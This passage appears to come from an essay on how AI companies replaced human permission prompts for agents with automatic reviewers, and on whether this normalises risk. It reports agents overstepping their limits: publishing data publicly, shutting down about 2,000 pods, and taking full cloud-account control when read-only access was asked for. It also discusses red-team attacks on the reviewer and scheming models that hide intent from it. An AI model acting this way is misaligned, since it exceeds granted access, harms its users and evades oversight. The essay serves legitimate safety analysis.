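One interpretation is that the companies always meant the launch restrictions to be temporary and relaxed them as they learned more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their decisions in roughly these terms. OpenAI tied Operator's refusals to an "early stage" and said it might revisit watch mode. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), Phillippi said Anthropic had spent several months testing auto mode against an average user.

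The history of auto mode in Claude Code is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic offered the mode as an option for months before changing the default. During those months, the company had outsiders attack the reviewer and tried to fix the problems they found.

Apollo Research ran one of these exercises over two weeks. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the updated reviewer on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had improved the reviewer generally, not just taught it to recognise Apollo's examples.

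The other changes fit this interpretation less well. OpenAI's replacement for ChatGPT agent launched without watch mode, and OpenAI published no assessment of the safeguards and real-world experience it had said it would consider.

GPT-5.4 scored no higher than GPT-5.2, so better test scores can't explain the change to confirmations either. OpenAI did not claim that agents had become better at asking for confirmation.

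A restriction is provisional in a stronger sense if the company says beforehand what would justify removing it. Outsiders can then check whether the company met its own standard. Without one, the company can stop testing when the results look good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have lifted the restriction on worse results.

### A weak safeguard replaced by a stronger one

Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that permission prompts never protected most users very well, and that an automatic reviewer does better. This argument doesn't depend on agents having become safer.

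Trębacz and colleagues make the case most directly, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". They argue that frequent prompts frustrate people, who respond by switching to Full Access, writing very broad allow rules, or approving commands they don't understand. A strict rule can therefore leave users less safe than a looser one they will tolerate. Anthropic says, for example, that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its software engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

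Some people outside the two companies agree. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that auto mode was not entirely safe but was much safer than bypass mode, and that many people had been approving requests mostly without thinking. Willison is more critical of auto mode but still prefers it to constant prompts.

The strongest evidence for the argument is Anthropic's tester study. Anthropic also described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company:

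- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role that gave full control of the whole cloud account.

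A person might have stopped some of these actions too. The mass shutdown would probably have alarmed anyone who read the command. The billing request better shows what a reviewer can add, because the user would have to know what the role allowed, which might not be clear from its name. Anthropic chose the three cases and did not compare them with what its staff would have approved.

Trębacz and colleagues also gave a reason to use a separate reviewer instead of training the working agent to be more careful. The working agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge whether an action should go ahead, and OpenAI can test that judgement separately and improve it without changing the working agent.

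This argument is limited to cases where a model took over a check from a person, as in OpenAI's Auto-review. It applies less well to the end of watch mode, because most of the new checks don't run continuously, and it can't justify bypass mode at all.

OpenAI's researchers also warned that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. A person reading the same requests would often be fooled too, so neither automatic nor manual approval is enough on its own.

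### One uneventful step after another

Rehberger, the security researcher who obtained Operator's instructions, is more critical. He argues that companies have come to trust AI systems that are not reliable enough to deserve it. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan. Willison (2025) endorsed Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and summarised Vaughan's idea. An organisation breaks a safety rule and nothing bad happens, so it keeps breaking the rule until doing so becomes normal practice. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

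Applied to agents, the argument is that a company removes one human check, sees no disaster, and takes this as evidence that it can remove another. Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". An agent may have avoided harm for a year because it resists attacks well or because few attackers have tried, and the company can't tell which from experience alone.

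Anthropic's apps show how much autonomy can build up in this way. In November 2025, users of its browser extension could approve a plan and let Claude carry out the whole task without asking again. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work that ran in an isolated virtual machine. By late March, Claude could click and type on the user's own computer while the user was away. In July, Cowork tasks could continue in the cloud after the user closed the laptop. In September, Anthropic began building Cowork into every conversation, and in October it announced auto mode as the default for most of its apps.

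Each step was fairly small and had an obvious use. But by autumn 2026, someone who had subscribed to a chatbot a year earlier could have an agent that worked across their files and accounts and rarely asked for permission. None of the release notes for these steps describes a decision to give Claude that much freedom.

Anthropic relaxed the restrictions in steps and announced each step separately, so outsiders never had a single proposal to examine. The company may have planned the whole sequence and tested each step privately, so this history does not prove that it became less cautious.

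Anthropic and OpenAI also both used their customers' habits to justify the next change, pointing out that many users had already got around the permission checks. If Rehberger is right, this is how standards slip, with people ignoring a rule and the company then changing it to match. But the same habits also support the case for replacing a weak safeguard. Whether the company has tested the replacement distinguishes the two cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such tests for coding agents, but Anthropic has not done so for its other apps.

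Some of Anthropic's behaviour also counts against Rehberger's explanation. Organisations where deviance has become normal tend to explain away their near misses, but Anthropic logs its agents' misbehaviour, has published examples from the log, and has tightened the reviewer's rules several times since March. Rehberger wrote his essay in December 2025, before either company had released an automatic reviewer, so he couldn't take into account the evidence they published later.

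Willison shares Rehberger's concern, although he doesn't always act on it. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, he said he got enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was also deeply worried about the risks. He has predicted that coding agents will have their own Challenger disaster in 2026, and wrote in August that he would dearly like to be proved wrong. Warnings alone are unlikely to change how most people work if someone who knows the risks this well still finds the freedom hard to give up.

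When Willison asked how Anthropic's staff ran Claude Code safely, Wu, who works there, told him that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack". She said that the risks from prompt injection and data theft were far lower than with the average human reviewer. After Anthropic published its results, Shihipar, also on its staff, joked that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out.

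Weeks after auto mode became the default, Rehberger reported an attack that got past it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with him that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox.

OpenAI's researchers were more cautious from the start. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and called it a compromise between a model's flexibility and a fixed rule's predictability. Anthropic likewise acknowledged in its August article that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

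The companies and their critics therefore agree that an automatic reviewer can fail, but they disagree about what to compare it with. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Willison's objection that protections based on AI are non-deterministic. The same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and an attacker can keep trying. A reviewer that misses some dangerous commands looks weak compared with a sandbox that blocks all network access, but strong compared with a person who approves nearly everything.
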